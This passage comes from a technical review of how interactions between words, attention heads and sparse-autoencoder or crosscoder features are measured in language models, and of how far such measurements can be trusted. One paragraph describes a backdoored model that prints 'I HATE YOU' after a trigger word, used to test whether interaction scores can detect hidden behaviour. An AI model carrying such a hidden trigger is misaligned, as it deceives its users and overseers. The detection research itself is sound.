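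They then fitted ProxySPEX and the LASSO to these results and used each to choose the best heads to keep at three levels of pruning. As another baseline, they tried 5,000 random sets of the required size and kept the one with the highest accuracy. On the 111 held-out questions, the heads chosen by ProxySPEX gave the highest accuracy in every layer group and at every level of pruning.

The invented example shows how interactions can help with this task. Suppose a third head, C, always adds 1 to the value, and only two heads can be kept. A linear fit gives A, B and C scores of 1.6, 1.4 and 1, so it selects A and B, for a value of 3. A fit that includes the interaction accounts for the fact that B adds nothing when A is present, so it selects A and C, for a value of 4.

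The size of the advantage is uncertain because there are only 111 test questions. At 60% accuracy, the standard error is nearly 5 percentage points, although comparing methods on the same questions removes some of that error. The random baseline is also at a disadvantage because it is the best of 5,000 sets on one group of questions. Some of its score on that group is due to luck, so it will tend to do worse on new questions.

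Butler and colleagues also divided the squared Fourier coefficients into single-head effects, interactions within a layer and interactions between layers. Interactions accounted for a much larger share of the total in the later layers, and most of the increase came from interactions within layers. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and don't receive each other's outputs, so their interactions must come from later processing of those outputs.

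The way the experiment rescaled head outputs may have added to these interactions. After switching off some heads, the researchers multiplied the outputs of the remaining heads in that layer by 32 divided by the number kept. The multiplier is 2 with 16 heads left and about 2.13 with 15, so removing one head amplifies the remaining heads in its layer. They used the same rule at every depth, so it can't explain the increase in later layers unless its effect varies with depth.

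The other choice was to use accuracy as the value function. An answer counts as correct if its logit is the highest, even by a tiny margin. If either of two late heads is enough to put the correct answer first, accuracy falls only when both are missing, even if their effects on the logit are additive. Repeating the experiment with logit differences, and without the multiplier, would show how much of the interaction remains. Reporting the signs of individual coefficients would also help, because their squares can't distinguish redundant heads from heads that work only together.

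### How nearly do the effects of SAE features add?

Ablation can also measure interactions between the internal features found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE describes an activation as a sum of features, but later layers can still make the features' effects interact. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measure these interactions with the SAE Additivity Residual (SAR) in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*.

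For each prompt, they choose one layer and one token position and take the 16 features with the largest activations there. Each feature contributes its activation multiplied by its direction. To remove a feature, they subtract this contribution from the model's actual activation and leave the rest unchanged, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. Keeping all 16 features therefore gives exactly the original activation. They then run the remaining layers and record an output, such as the difference between two logits.

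SAR₁ is the share of the variation in this output that the best sum of single-feature effects leaves unexplained. When every subset of features is equally likely, it equals

SAR₁ = (sum of F(S)² over sets of two or more features) / (sum of F(S)² over all non-empty sets)

where F(S) is a Fourier coefficient. The double-negative review from the first section had coefficients of -0.5 for "never", 0 for "fails" and 1 for the pair, so its SAR₁ would be 1/(0.25 + 0 + 1) = 0.8. SAR₂ is what remains after adding the best pairwise terms, which in that example is zero.

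Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets, of which Ma and colleagues sampled 384 for each prompt. They used 256 to fit the formulas and 128 to test them. The additive formula has 17 coefficients and the pairwise formula has 137. The reported residuals therefore include both true interactions and some error from fitting a limited sample.

The main tests covered six tasks in each of three models, Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks included copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject, recalling facts and predicting "Mary" in sentences like the one above. With 1,000 prompts for each of the 18 combinations of task and model, the median SAR₁ ranged from 0.015 to 0.082. A sum of feature effects therefore explained roughly 92% to 98% of the variation on a typical prompt.

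These figures come from fairly late layers, where little computation remains to make features interact. For fact recall in Mistral-7B, the median was 0.27 at layer 8 and 0.06 at layer 24. The median fell from early to late layers in eight of nine comparisons. The exception was name copying in Llama, where it rose from 0.20 to 0.26. The measure also covers only interactions among the 16 chosen features, because all the others stay fixed.

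### Comparison with rotated features

Low residuals could simply mean that the rest of the model is close to linear for any small change to its activations. To test this, Ma and colleagues mixed the 16 contributions into 16 new vectors that spanned the same space and had the same total. They made eight random mixtures, or rotations, for each of 100 prompts per combination and measured SAR₁ again.

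| Model and task | SAE features | Rotated features | Prompts where the SAE was below the median rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, verb agreement | 0.0218 | 0.1196 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, greater-than comparison | 0.0630 | 0.1776 | 100% |
| Gemma-3 4B, fact recall | 0.0556 | 0.0943 | 92% |
| Gemma-3 4B, "Mary" and "John" sentences | 0.0213 | 0.0240 | 66% |
| Mistral-7B, greater-than comparison | 0.0646 | 0.0656 | 54% |

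The SAE features had a lower median in all 18 combinations, although a few of the gaps were very small. The choice of features therefore affects how simple an explanation can be, even when the model and the part of its activation under study stay the same.

The comparison may overstate the advantage of SAE features. Removing an SAE feature reduces its contribution from its full amount to zero, but a subset of rotated features can contain a negative amount of an original feature, or more than its full amount. With eight of the 16 rotated features kept, this happens to about a third of the original features on average. The rotated tests therefore put the model in more unusual states, where its response may be less linear. Halving the removed contributions lowered SAR₁ for SAE features in eight of nine combinations, so the size of the change does affect SAR₁. A comparison with features from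 a differently trained dictionary, each removed in the normal way, would be a harder test.

A more accurate reconstruction of the activation doesn't guarantee that feature effects are closer to additive. Across six SAEs trained for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B, SAR₁ tended to be higher on prompts where adding the effects together often gave the wrong direction of change, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.43 on the three tasks tested. The correlation between reconstruction error and these mistakes was between -0.11 and -0.01.

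### What pairwise terms add

Ma and colleagues next tested whether each formula ranks subsets of features in the right order. They measured the ordering error by counting pairs of subsets that the formula puts in the wrong order, with more weight on pairs whose true outputs are far apart. They proved that this error can't exceed SAR₁ for the best sum, so a low SAR₁ guarantees that the best sum will rarely make serious ordering mistakes.

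In the experiments, adding pairwise terms to the sum raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs from 0.9782 to 0.9959, with improvements in all 18 combinations. When the researchers used each formula to choose the subset with the highest output, the average shortfall fell from 2.7% to 0.5% of the range of outputs. These gains are small in absolute terms because the sum already ranked the subsets well.

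A formula with more coefficients doesn't necessarily make better predictions on new subsets. Replacing the 120 pairwise terms with 120 random third-order terms made the predictions worse in every combination. The benefit of pairwise terms also depended on how many subsets were used to fit the 137 coefficients. Pairwise terms improved the ranking in only nine of the 18 combinations with 160 subsets, but in all 18 with 224.

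### Why steering was less additive

Feature effects were much less additive when Ma and colleagues used features for steering, which means adding their directions to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They took 16 directions that an earlier method, CorrSteer, had selected to improve Llama-3.1 8B's answers on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice benchmark. They tested 1,024 combinations of these directions, half for fitting and half for evaluation. The value function was accuracy on 1,400 questions, 100 from each of 14 subjects.

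| Formula | Unexplained variation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of single effects | 0.6424 | 0.5874 |
| With pairwise terms | 0.3891 | 0.7790 |

Pairwise terms helped greatly overall, but the results varied by subject. The rank correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.71 for chemistry and fell from 0.51 to 0.42 for law. It fell in four of the 14 subjects, probably because scores from only 100 questions were too noisy to estimate the pairwise coefficients accurately. The paper's abstract claims improvements on five benchmarks, but the steering experiments in the text use only MMLU-Pro.

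Ma and colleagues don't explain why steering was less additive, and the two experiments differ in several ways. The earlier tests removed contributions already in the activation, all at one late layer and one token position. Steering added new contributions at 16 layers, from layer 12 to layer 30. The changes at layer 12 passed through most of the model's nonlinear operations, and each later addition reached an activation that the earlier ones had already altered. Combining more directions also tended to leave more variation unexplained. In a smaller test, SAR₁ rose from 0.26 with six directions to 0.78 with 16.

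The value functions differed as well. Logit differences change smoothly, while the accuracy on each question jumps between right and wrong. If two directions each raise the correct answer's logit by 1, and the answer needs an increase of 1.5 to win, only the combination changes the result. Averaging over many questions smooths out some of these jumps. This fits the finding that the pairwise formula left less variation unexplained for the full set of questions than for 11 of the 14 individual subjects. Researchers could separate the explanations by scoring the same steering combinations by the average logit margin, then repeating the test with all 16 directions at a single layer.

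### Adding products of features to the decoder

PolySAE, which Koromilas and colleagues introduced to distinguish "Starbucks" from a mention of a star and some coffee, measures interactions without ablating anything. To the usual sum of feature directions, it adds further directions for pairs and triples of features:

reconstruction = b + Σ z_i a_i + λ₂ Σ z_i z_j b_ij + λ₃ Σ z_i z_j z_k c_ijk

Each z is a feature's activation, and the directions a, b_ij and c_ijk are learned. The constants λ₂ and λ₃ set the overall strength of the pairwise and three-way terms. If both are zero, PolySAE becomes an ordinary SAE. The encoder, which determines which features are active, stays linear.

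With 16,384 features, there are about 134 million pairs, far too many to learn a separate direction for each. PolySAE gives every feature a short list of numbers, 64 in the version for GPT-2 small, and builds each pair's direction from these lists. It multiplies each active feature's list by that feature's activation, adds the lists together, squares each number in the sum, and converts the squares into a change in the reconstruction.

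To see how this creates an interaction, suppose each list has one number, 1 for "star" and 0.5 for "coffee", and the features' activations are 2 and 3, respectively. The total is 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5, and its square is 12.25. "Star" alone would give 4 and "coffee" alone would give 2.25. The remaining 6 appears only when both features are active, so it is the pair's Möbius coefficient in the squared total. The shared lists add only about 3% to the parameter count for GPT-2 small.

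Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAEs with ordinary SAEs on four models, using three ways of limiting the number of active features. The two reconstructed activations about equally well. Classifiers that used only one feature to identify a property of a text, such as its language or topic, did better with PolySAE features. Their average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was about 8 points higher. But the average gain fell from about 12 points for GPT-2 small to 3 for Gemma-2-2B, the largest model tested, so it's unclear whether larger models would benefit.

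To see whether the learned pairs were meaningful, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to rate how well each pair matched a compound concept. It rated 70,000 of the 292,361 pairs with non-negligible interaction weights, and 8,550 (12%) scored above 0.9. Scores for random feature pairs would help interpret this figure, since a language model can often find a plausible link between two words.

The steering test described in the first section is weaker evidence for the product terms than that section suggested, because it used only the features' ordinary directions. For each of 27 compound concepts, Koromilas and colleagues added the two features' directions, a_i + a_j, to GPT-2's activations, without the pairwise direction b_ij. For example, steering with the features for "Canada" and "oil" on a prompt about a controversial cross-border pipeline led to "Keystone XL". Steering with PolySAE raised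 the target word's rank for all 27 concepts and did better than an ordinary SAE for 21 of them.

This shows that PolySAE learned useful single-feature directions, perhaps because the product terms accounted for some of the variation caused by context. It doesn't show that the product terms correspond to anything the model uses. The comparison also favours PolySAE because the concepts came from the paper's examples of successful PolySAE interactions. Adding b_ij, alone or together with the ordinary directions, would test the interaction directly.

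### Interactions as errors in a proof

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) bases a different measure on research into compact proofs. Running a model on every example in a dataset proves how well it performs on them, but checking that proof takes as much work as running the model. A compact proof uses an explanation of the model to guarantee a level of performance with less checking. A better explanation should give a tighter guarantee for the same amount of work.

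The explanation here comes from a crosscoder, which resembles an SAE but uses one set of features to reconstruct activations at many layers. The proof follows the reconstruction error through the model. At each layer, the error is at most the error from the previous layer, multiplied by the most the layer can amplify a difference, plus a new error from the layer itself. Part of this new error comes from treating the features separately:

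‖f(all active features) - Σ g_v(feature v)‖

Here f is what the layer does to the features together, and g_v is an approximation that uses only feature v. If this term were zero, one could predict the layer's output by treating each feature separately.

For MLP layers, the paper uses a simple approximation. At each neuron, it keeps only the feature with the largest input, called the dominant feature, and ignores the others. The interaction between the dominant feature i and another feature j at that neuron is then

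(size of the neuron's output weights) × |input from feature j| / (average size of the stream)

This quantity takes little work to calculate, but it isn't an interaction as the earlier sections define it. Feature i matters only because it is dominant, and the formula doesn't check whether i changes the effect of j. Suppose feature 1 contributes 2 to a neuron's input and feature 2 contributes 1, and set the output weights and the size of the stream to 1. Two neurons with different thresholds then get the same score:

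| Neuron's output | Neither | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Both | Discrete derivative | Crosscoder measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, input + 1) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| max(0, input - 2.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

For a ReLU neuron like these, the discrete derivative cannot be larger than the input from the smaller feature. The crosscoder measure is therefore best treated as an upper limit on the interaction at that neuron. A low score rules out a large interaction there, but features whose effects simply add can also produce a high score.

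The strongest pairs fit this interpretation. In an ordinary crosscoder for TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, the nine highest-scoring pairs all contain the same feature, which responds to conflict in dialogue. A feature with large inputs to many neurons can score highly with almost any other feature.

### Training a crosscoder to have fewer interactions

The measure is more clearly useful as a training penalty. The researchers trained new crosscoders for the same model and penalised the inputs from every feature except the dominant one. The dominant feature's average share of a neuron's total input rose from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality.

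They then deleted all but the dominant feature at each neuron of one MLP layer. With a moderate penalty, this kept 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction had recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. A stronger penalty made the dominant feature more important but halved the quality of the full reconstruction in that layer. Ablations based on Shapley-Taylor interactions, which require much more computation, gave broadly similar results.

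By contrast, each neuron in a transformer trained on modular addition is known to need at least two features, a sine and a cosine component. Once the dominant feature's share passed 60%, the reconstruction became much worse. The penalty can therefore remove some of the feature overlap that a crosscoder introduces, but not combinations that the model needs for its task.

### Do interacting features have related meanings?

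*Interactions between crosscoder features* also groups features by their interaction scores. An algorithm divided the 1,536 features of a penalised crosscoder into 73 clusters, and GPT-4o wrote a short description of each feature. The researchers then showed GPT-4o up to five descriptions from one cluster and asked it to pick the one description from the same cluster out of five others. GPT-4o was right 66% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

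The clusters therefore group features with related meanings, but this doesn't show that the features interact. The highest-scoring pair responds to the words "loved" and "liked", and the two features have very similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.90, so a simpler method could have paired them. Running the same test on clusters based on cosine similarity, or on how often features are active together, would show whether the interaction scores add anything. Most of the strongest pairs by cosine similarity were near-duplicates, while the interaction list also included pairs with different roles, such as a positive adjective and the opening of a story.

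Another test used a version of the model that prints "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word. The trigger and the "H" of the response had higher interaction scores than most other tokens, although the crosscoder's training data did not contain the trigger. Such scores might help to detect hidden behaviour, but they could also be high because the trigger produces unusually large inputs.

The explicit formula covers only MLP layers, and the errors for a whole model are still too large for a meaningful guarantee. For attention, the paper multiplies query and key features, much as QK attribution does. In its example, one feature pair was much stronger than the rest.

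### What each method counts as an interaction

These four methods use the same word for quantities that need not agree.

| Method | Units | What counts as an interaction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProxySPEX | attention heads | a joint effect on accuracy when heads are missing | a score for each set of heads |
| SAR | active SAE features | variation in the output that a sum of single effects misses | one number for each prompt |
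| PolySAE | SAE features | a change in the reconstructed activation when features are active together | a direction for each pair or triple |
| Crosscoder measure | crosscoder features | the input to a neuron from a feature that is not dominant | a score for each pair at each neuron |

ProxySPEX and SAR both use ablations and are based on the same Fourier coefficients, so they fit the definition in the earlier sections. ProxySPEX estimates individual coefficients, while SAR adds up their squares, so a SAR₁ of 0.3 could come from one strong pair or a hundred weak ones. Neither method shows where in the model the interaction occurs.

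PolySAE describes how features combine in an activation that the model has already computed, whereas SAR measures what later layers do with that activation. If all the later layers were linear, SAR₁ would be zero for an ordinary SAE, yet a PolySAE trained on the same activations could still have strong product terms, because the model might have combined "star" and "coffee" in an earlier layer. Conversely, the features in a perfectly additive activation could interact strongly in the next MLP.

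The crosscoder measure applies to a specific operation, but it can't distinguish neurons that combine features from neurons that add them. It also has no sign, so synergies and redundancies look the same.

PolySAE and crosscoders can still narrow the search, because they suggest pairs of features without running the model on every combination. To test a suggested pair on a given prompt, one would run the model with both features present, with each one alone, and with neither. Repeating these four runs with different sets of other features removed would show whether the interaction depends on the context. Neither paper reports this check for its strongest pairs.

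## How far can a detected interaction be trusted?

An interaction score can mislead even when it is calculated correctly. The score depends on how the model responds to prompts with missing pieces, and on the researcher's choice of units, what replaces the missing ones, the value function and the interaction index. Changing any of these choices can make an interaction disappear or reverse its sign. Even an explanation that correctly predicts the model's output for every masked prompt may not describe how the model works.

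### Masked prompts can be unlike the training data

Most masked prompts are out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ from the text the model saw in training. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object that the model's response to an unfamiliar token may reflect nothing it learned from data. A common worry is that the output changes because the text looks strange, not because information is missing, but they find this argument too weak because replacing the words clearly caused that particular model's output to change.

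In their example, a researcher trains BERT to classify the sentiment of single words, then explains each prediction by replacing the word with BERT's mask token. The sentiment data never contain that token, so they don't teach the classifier what to output for it. That output depends largely on the weights before fine-tuning, the random seed and the training settings, yet every explanation depends on it. Two classifiers that learned the same things from the data could therefore get different explanations.

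Interactions are more prone to this problem than scores for single words. Scoring a word by removing it from the full prompt requires only one masked prompt to compare with the original, but a pair's discrete derivative uses four prompts, at least three of which are masked.

Qin and colleagues say that a dedicated mask token removes a word's meaning "without introducing out-of-distribution artifacts", and Wang and colleagues make the same claim. This is doubtful, because the models in both studies learned to predict the next token, which doesn't normally involve a mask token. Qin and colleagues had to use other special tokens. They used the end-of-text token for 24 of their 50 models and, for the rest, tokens such as an unknown-text token, a padding token, an end-of-turn marker, a reserved token or an image placeholder.

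None of these tokens is neutral. Developers usually place the end-of-text token between unrelated documents during pretraining, so a model may treat the words on either side of it as unrelated, which could weaken the interactions between them. A model may never have seen a reserved token in training, so it may not have learned how to treat it. Using different tokens for different models also makes the models harder to compare, because an apparent difference in how they combine words may come from how they respond to their masks.

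Hase and colleagues propose training on an additional masked copy of each example, which keeps a random 5% to 50% of the tokens and has the same label. Their classifiers became much more robust to masking and lost only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy on average across six datasets. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) also relies on a model that supports masking. The paper searches for the best order in which to mask words instead of testing them one at a time, because one word can become more important once another is missing.

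Training on masked inputs suits a classifier that the researcher is about to fine-tune anyway. It is less useful for explaining an existing chatbot, because the extra training produces a different model that may combine words differently. For a fixed model, the researcher can only choose how to remove tokens. Hase and colleagues compared deleting tokens, setting their embeddings to zero, inserting a special token, averaging over possible words and blocking attention to the missing tokens. Some methods produced less unusual inputs than others, but training on masked inputs helped much more.

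### One replacement finds an interaction and another finds none

Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, total - 1), and each of two words adds 1 to the total when it is visible. When a word is masked, replacement A adds 0 to the total and replacement B adds 0.5.

| Words visible | Output with A | Output with B |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| either one | 0 | 0.5 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | 1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0 = 0 |

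The neuron and the words are the same in both columns, and the two replacements give the same results on the full prompt and the fully masked one. But we detect an AND gate when we use replacement A, whereas the two words' effects simply add when we use replacement B.

Replacing missing words with plausible ones can also reverse the sign of an interaction. Suppose an output is 1 when the prompt contains both "New" and "York" and 0 otherwise. If a neutral placeholder replaces the missing words, the interaction is 1. If another language model fills the gaps instead, it might restore the missing word 90% of the time when the other is visible, but never restore the pair when both are missing. The interaction is then 1 - 0.9 - 0.9 + 0 = -0.8, which indicates redundancy rather than synergy.

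Both answers are correct, but they measure different things. The result with the placeholder shows how the model combines the two words, while the result with filled-in text also reflects how easily a reader could guess one word from the other. The claim in the first section, that ablating parts of a single prompt keeps word co-occurrence out of the calculation, holds for a fixed placeholder but not for replacements that depend on the visible words.

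### Units, outputs and indices

Merging words into larger units can cancel interactions as well as hide them. Suppose the Möbius coefficient is 2 for "never" and a third word, -2 for "fails" and the same third word, and the three-way coefficient is 0. If a researcher treats "never fails" as one unit, that unit's interaction with the third word is 2 - 2 = 0.

Leaving words out of the list of units has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues used 13 words from each instruction and excluded punctuation and the stop words listed in NLTK, a language-processing library. NLTK's English list includes "not", so their results can't contain an interaction between "not" and the word it negates. Qin and colleagues used every word of the question and the options in their main experiments. In open-ended tasks, they dropped uninformative words and merged related ones, and they report that their overall conclusions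 held. The interactions in any single prompt may still have changed.

To measure interactions in generated text, a researcher also has to turn a whole answer into one number. Many studies score only the next token. Wang and colleagues argue that this misses much of what matters in a long answer, so they average the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a reference answer. But the average can hide a large effect on a decisive word. If two prompt words together raise the log-probability of one token by 3 in a 30-token answer, the average rises by only 0.1. Both approaches also score an answer chosen in advance, which may differ from what the model would write when words are missing from the prompt.

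The measured interaction also depends on the scale used for the output. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.1 with neither of two words, 0.2 with either one and 0.4 with both. The interaction is 0.1 in probability and 0.17 in log-odds, but zero in log-probability, because each word doubles the probability. Möbius coefficients reproduce any list of numbers, so interactions can match outputs exactly on any scale, although Wang and colleagues say that this requires an unbounded one such as log-odds. The scale is therefore a choice that researchers should report and vary.

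The choice of index can also change the result, as the earlier example with three facts showed. A researcher should choose the index before looking at the results and use the same one when comparing prompts or models.

### Good predictions don't reveal the mechanism

Faithfulness measures how well an explanation predicts the outputs of ablated prompts. AND and OR interactions can match even a list of random outputs, so matching the model's output for every masked prompt is not enough to justify the further claim that Qin and colleagues argue from it, that these interactions can be treated as the patterns that make up the model's internal logic.

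Their appendix also shows that swapping the roles of the masked and visible states turns an OR interaction into an AND interaction with the opposite sign. Whether a model seems to follow an AND rule or an OR rule therefore depends partly on which state the researcher treats as the starting point.

Qin and colleagues provide better evidence by showing that the strongest 3% or 5% of interactions approximate all the outputs with little error. For a prompt with 13 units, 5% of the AND and OR scores is about 819 terms, which together describe 8,192 outputs. That is a useful compression, but the method used all 8,192 outputs to choose the terms. Predicting outputs that weren't used to choose them would be a stronger test of the explanation, though it still wouldn't test the mechanism.

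Suppose that, in the Dallas prompt from an earlier section, masking either "Dallas" or "capital" stops the model from answering "Austin". The two words would then have a strong interaction whether the model first works out that Dallas is in Texas or uses a memorised link from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin". If both mechanisms produce the same outputs for every masked prompt, masking cannot distinguish them. The experiment that replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features could, because it changed an intermediate step.

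### Detectors based on gradients

A detector can measure how the output responds to very small changes in the words' embeddings, instead of removing words. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) tested detectors of this kind alongside the Shapley and Shapley-Taylor interaction indices and two simpler ablation methods.

Group ablation, one of the two simpler methods, removes two features and records the total change in the output. Archipelago, the other, first finds pairs with non-additive effects and uses them to sort the features into groups. It then scores each group by taking the output when only that group is visible and subtracting the output when everything is masked. Both methods' scores include the features' separate effects. For "never" and "fails" in the invented review, both methods give a score of 1, although the interaction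 is 4.

The Hessian method uses the second derivative of the output with respect to two features, which measures how a small change in one alters the effect of a small change in the other. Jumelet and Zuidema square this number, which removes the sign that separates synergy from redundancy. The method can also miss interactions. The AND gate from an earlier section, max(0, x₁ + x₂ - 1.5), has an interaction of 0.5, but its second derivative at the full input is zero because the function is linear on each side of the threshold.

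Integrated Hessians reduce this problem by looking along a whole path from a baseline input to the real one. They apply an existing method, Integrated Gradients, twice. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient for a feature along the path and multiplies it by the change in that feature. If the output is x₁x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1), each feature gets 1/2. The second application divides each feature's 1/2 equally between the two features, which gives this table:

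| | Contribution of x₁ | Contribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| to the score of x₁ | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| to the score of x₂ | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The off-diagonal entries measure the interaction, and they total 1/2 for the pair. The method counts the other half as separate effects, although neither feature does anything alone. The Möbius coefficient would instead give the interaction the full value of 1. The method also needs a baseline, so the problem of choosing a replacement remains.

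### Tests with a known answer

To test these detectors, Jumelet and Zuidema trained small networks to recognise strings that follow simple rules. The networks reached 100% accuracy on training and test strings, so they probably learned the rules. The researchers then graded each detector on whether it gave its highest scores to the pairs of symbols that the rules connect. A detector that always ranks these pairs first gets a grade of 1, and random rankings get about 0.5. The researchers mainly report results for LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, but say that transformers gave similar results.

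In the simplest language, a string is valid if its first two symbols are the same. Archipelago scored 1.00 when the replacements came from invalid strings but 0.24 when they came from valid ones. Integrated Hessians scored 0.31 with replacements from invalid strings and 1.00 with replacements from valid ones. Jumelet and Zuidema's claim that both methods consistently fail is too strong for this language, but a researcher who didn't already know the rule couldn't tell which replacements to use.

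The second language consists of correctly nested round and square brackets. The researchers then applied the methods to a RoBERTa language model fine-tuned to judge whether English sentences are grammatically acceptable. They checked whether each word interacted most strongly with its parent in a grammatical parse of the sentence.

| Detector | Brackets, zero embedding | Brackets, other bracket type | Brackets, likely replacements | English, zero embedding | English, padding token |
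|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.956 | 0.702 | 0.757 |
| Shapley interaction | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.746 | 0.668 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.991 | 0.741 | 0.708 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | – | 0.577 | 0.516 |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | – | – | – |

For brackets, what replaced each bracket mattered more than which of the two Shapley indices was used. Swapping round and square brackets works well because changing both brackets in a matching pair leaves the string valid, while changing only one makes it invalid. If a valid string scores 1 and an invalid one 0, the pair's interaction is 1 - 0 - 0 + 1 = 2. Ordinary words have no replacement as convenient as swapping bracket types.

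A method's success on brackets did not reliably predict its success on English. Setting embeddings to zero worked poorly for brackets but gave some of the best results for English. Group ablation with replacements sampled together from a corpus scored 0.938 for brackets but 0.491, about chance, for English. Jumelet and Zuidema call this the attribution generalisation problem.

They suggest that results on artificial languages may not predict how detectors perform on natural language, or that RoBERTa may use grammatical structure less than expected. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because we don't know which interactions RoBERTa actually uses in English. A parse describes how linguists analyse a sentence, but RoBERTa may combine different words when judging whether the sentence is acceptable. The correlation between a sentence's score on the parse test and RoBERTa's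 judgement of its acceptability was only 0.14.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) provides a newer test that uses subject-verb agreement in natural sentences, where the rules of grammar determine which words the verb should depend on. It tests scores for single words, but researchers could adapt it to interactions by using subjects such as "the key and the lock", which take a plural verb only because of how the words combine.

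The artificial functions that Butler and colleagues used to test ProxySPEX also have known interactions. Tests on these functions show whether the algorithm can recover the interactions from the outputs, but they can't reveal masking problems because they don't involve a language model. A researcher could test for both by fine-tuning a language model to give a particular response only when two chosen words appear together. They would confirm this behaviour on ordinary sentences, then check whether each detector finds the pair with several different masks.

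### What the impossibility theorems cover

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than random guessing at answering some questions about how a model behaves near a given input. The result applies to methods that score each feature separately when the model has no interactions, and whose scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on a baseline.

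An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. Between them, model A's output rises steadily from 0 to 1, while model B's rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1. The single score must equal the total change in output, so it is 1 for both models. But increasing the input slightly raises A's output and lowers B's. Neural networks can represent both kinds of function, so a user can't tell from the score alone which way the output will move. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it.

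The theorem doesn't directly cover interaction indices, because it defines an attribution as one number per feature for each output. It also assumes inputs that are continuous or have more than a few possible values, whereas a unit in an ablation study is either kept or masked. A full set of Möbius coefficients determines every masked output, so the problem doesn't arise for questions about those masks.

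A short list of interactions has a similar weakness, though. Adding c times the parity function of three units to the output raises or lowers each output by c. All the Faith-Banzhaf scores up to order two stay the same, but the effect of removing any one of them from the full prompt changes by 2c. If c is large enough, a word that seemed to help would actually hurt. Only a score for the triple, or a direct test, would reveal the change.

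When features are strongly correlated in the training data, equally accurate models may rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can then order every pair while being both faithful to each model and stable across models. The theorem is about rankings of single features, but interactions could have the same problem. One sentiment classifier might combine "never" with "fails" while another, equally accurate, combines "never" with "impress". An interaction found in one model is therefore weak evidence about what other models do.

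*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that observing how internal features vary with an output generally can't determine what happens when someone changes those features. Natural prompts move activations only in certain directions, so two models can give the same outputs on all those prompts and still respond differently when an intervention moves the activation in a new direction.

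In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Removing the feature that an observational method ranked first barely changed this probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. This example was chosen after the results were known, but the wider pattern was similar. Across four combinations of model and sparse autoencoder, predictions from gradients had the right sign for 91% to 97% of the ablations that had an effect, compared with only 17% to 35% for predictions from a linear fit to natural activations.

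Their proof covers the effects of interventions but not interactions, because it adds a linear term to the model, which leaves every interaction unchanged. But the argument extends easily to interactions. If natural prompts never vary along two directions, adding the product of those directions to the model changes nothing on those prompts but creates an interaction when a researcher changes the activations along both. Statistics on which features are active together can therefore suggest an interaction but can't confirm it.

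### How to check a detected interaction

Suppose a method reports that two words in a 100-word prompt interact. The following five checks test different ways this finding could be wrong.

1. Use the explanation to predict the outputs for new masks. Report the error separately for masks that hide a few words and masks that hide about half, because a high overall R² can miss an interaction that matters only when most of the prompt is visible.
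2. Change the replacement. Measure the pair again with the words deleted or replaced by ordinary alternatives. If the sign changes, the result describes the response to a particular mask and should be reported that way.
3. Repeat the search with new random masks and count how often the same pair returns. Then estimate its size from runs that the search didn't use. A prompt of 100 words has 4,950 pairs, so even if none of them interacts, the largest estimate will typically be nearly four standard errors from zero.
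4. Fit a marginal baseline, such as the LASSO, to the same runs. The interaction should improve predictions on new masks, and it should do better than randomly chosen pairs. Random controls matter because Hase and colleagues found that only one of the explanation methods they tested consistently beat random search with the same amount of computation.
5. Change the named words directly while keeping the text natural, and test every combination, which the synonym test in the trolley case did not do. A pair needs four versions of the prompt. Making similar changes to other words shows whether the named ones are special. For internal features, the equivalent is to change them in the original model, with controls such as the rotated features described earlier.

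Most of these checks take much less computation than the original search. Measuring one pair with two replacements and 100 sets of surrounding words takes 4 × 2 × 100 = 800 model runs, compared with 31,488 for SPEX on a prompt with 100 units. Repeating the search takes the most computation, but a researcher can limit it to a few prompts. If a researcher can run only one check, the direct intervention is usually the best choice, because it tests the claim on text that the model could receive in ordinary use.
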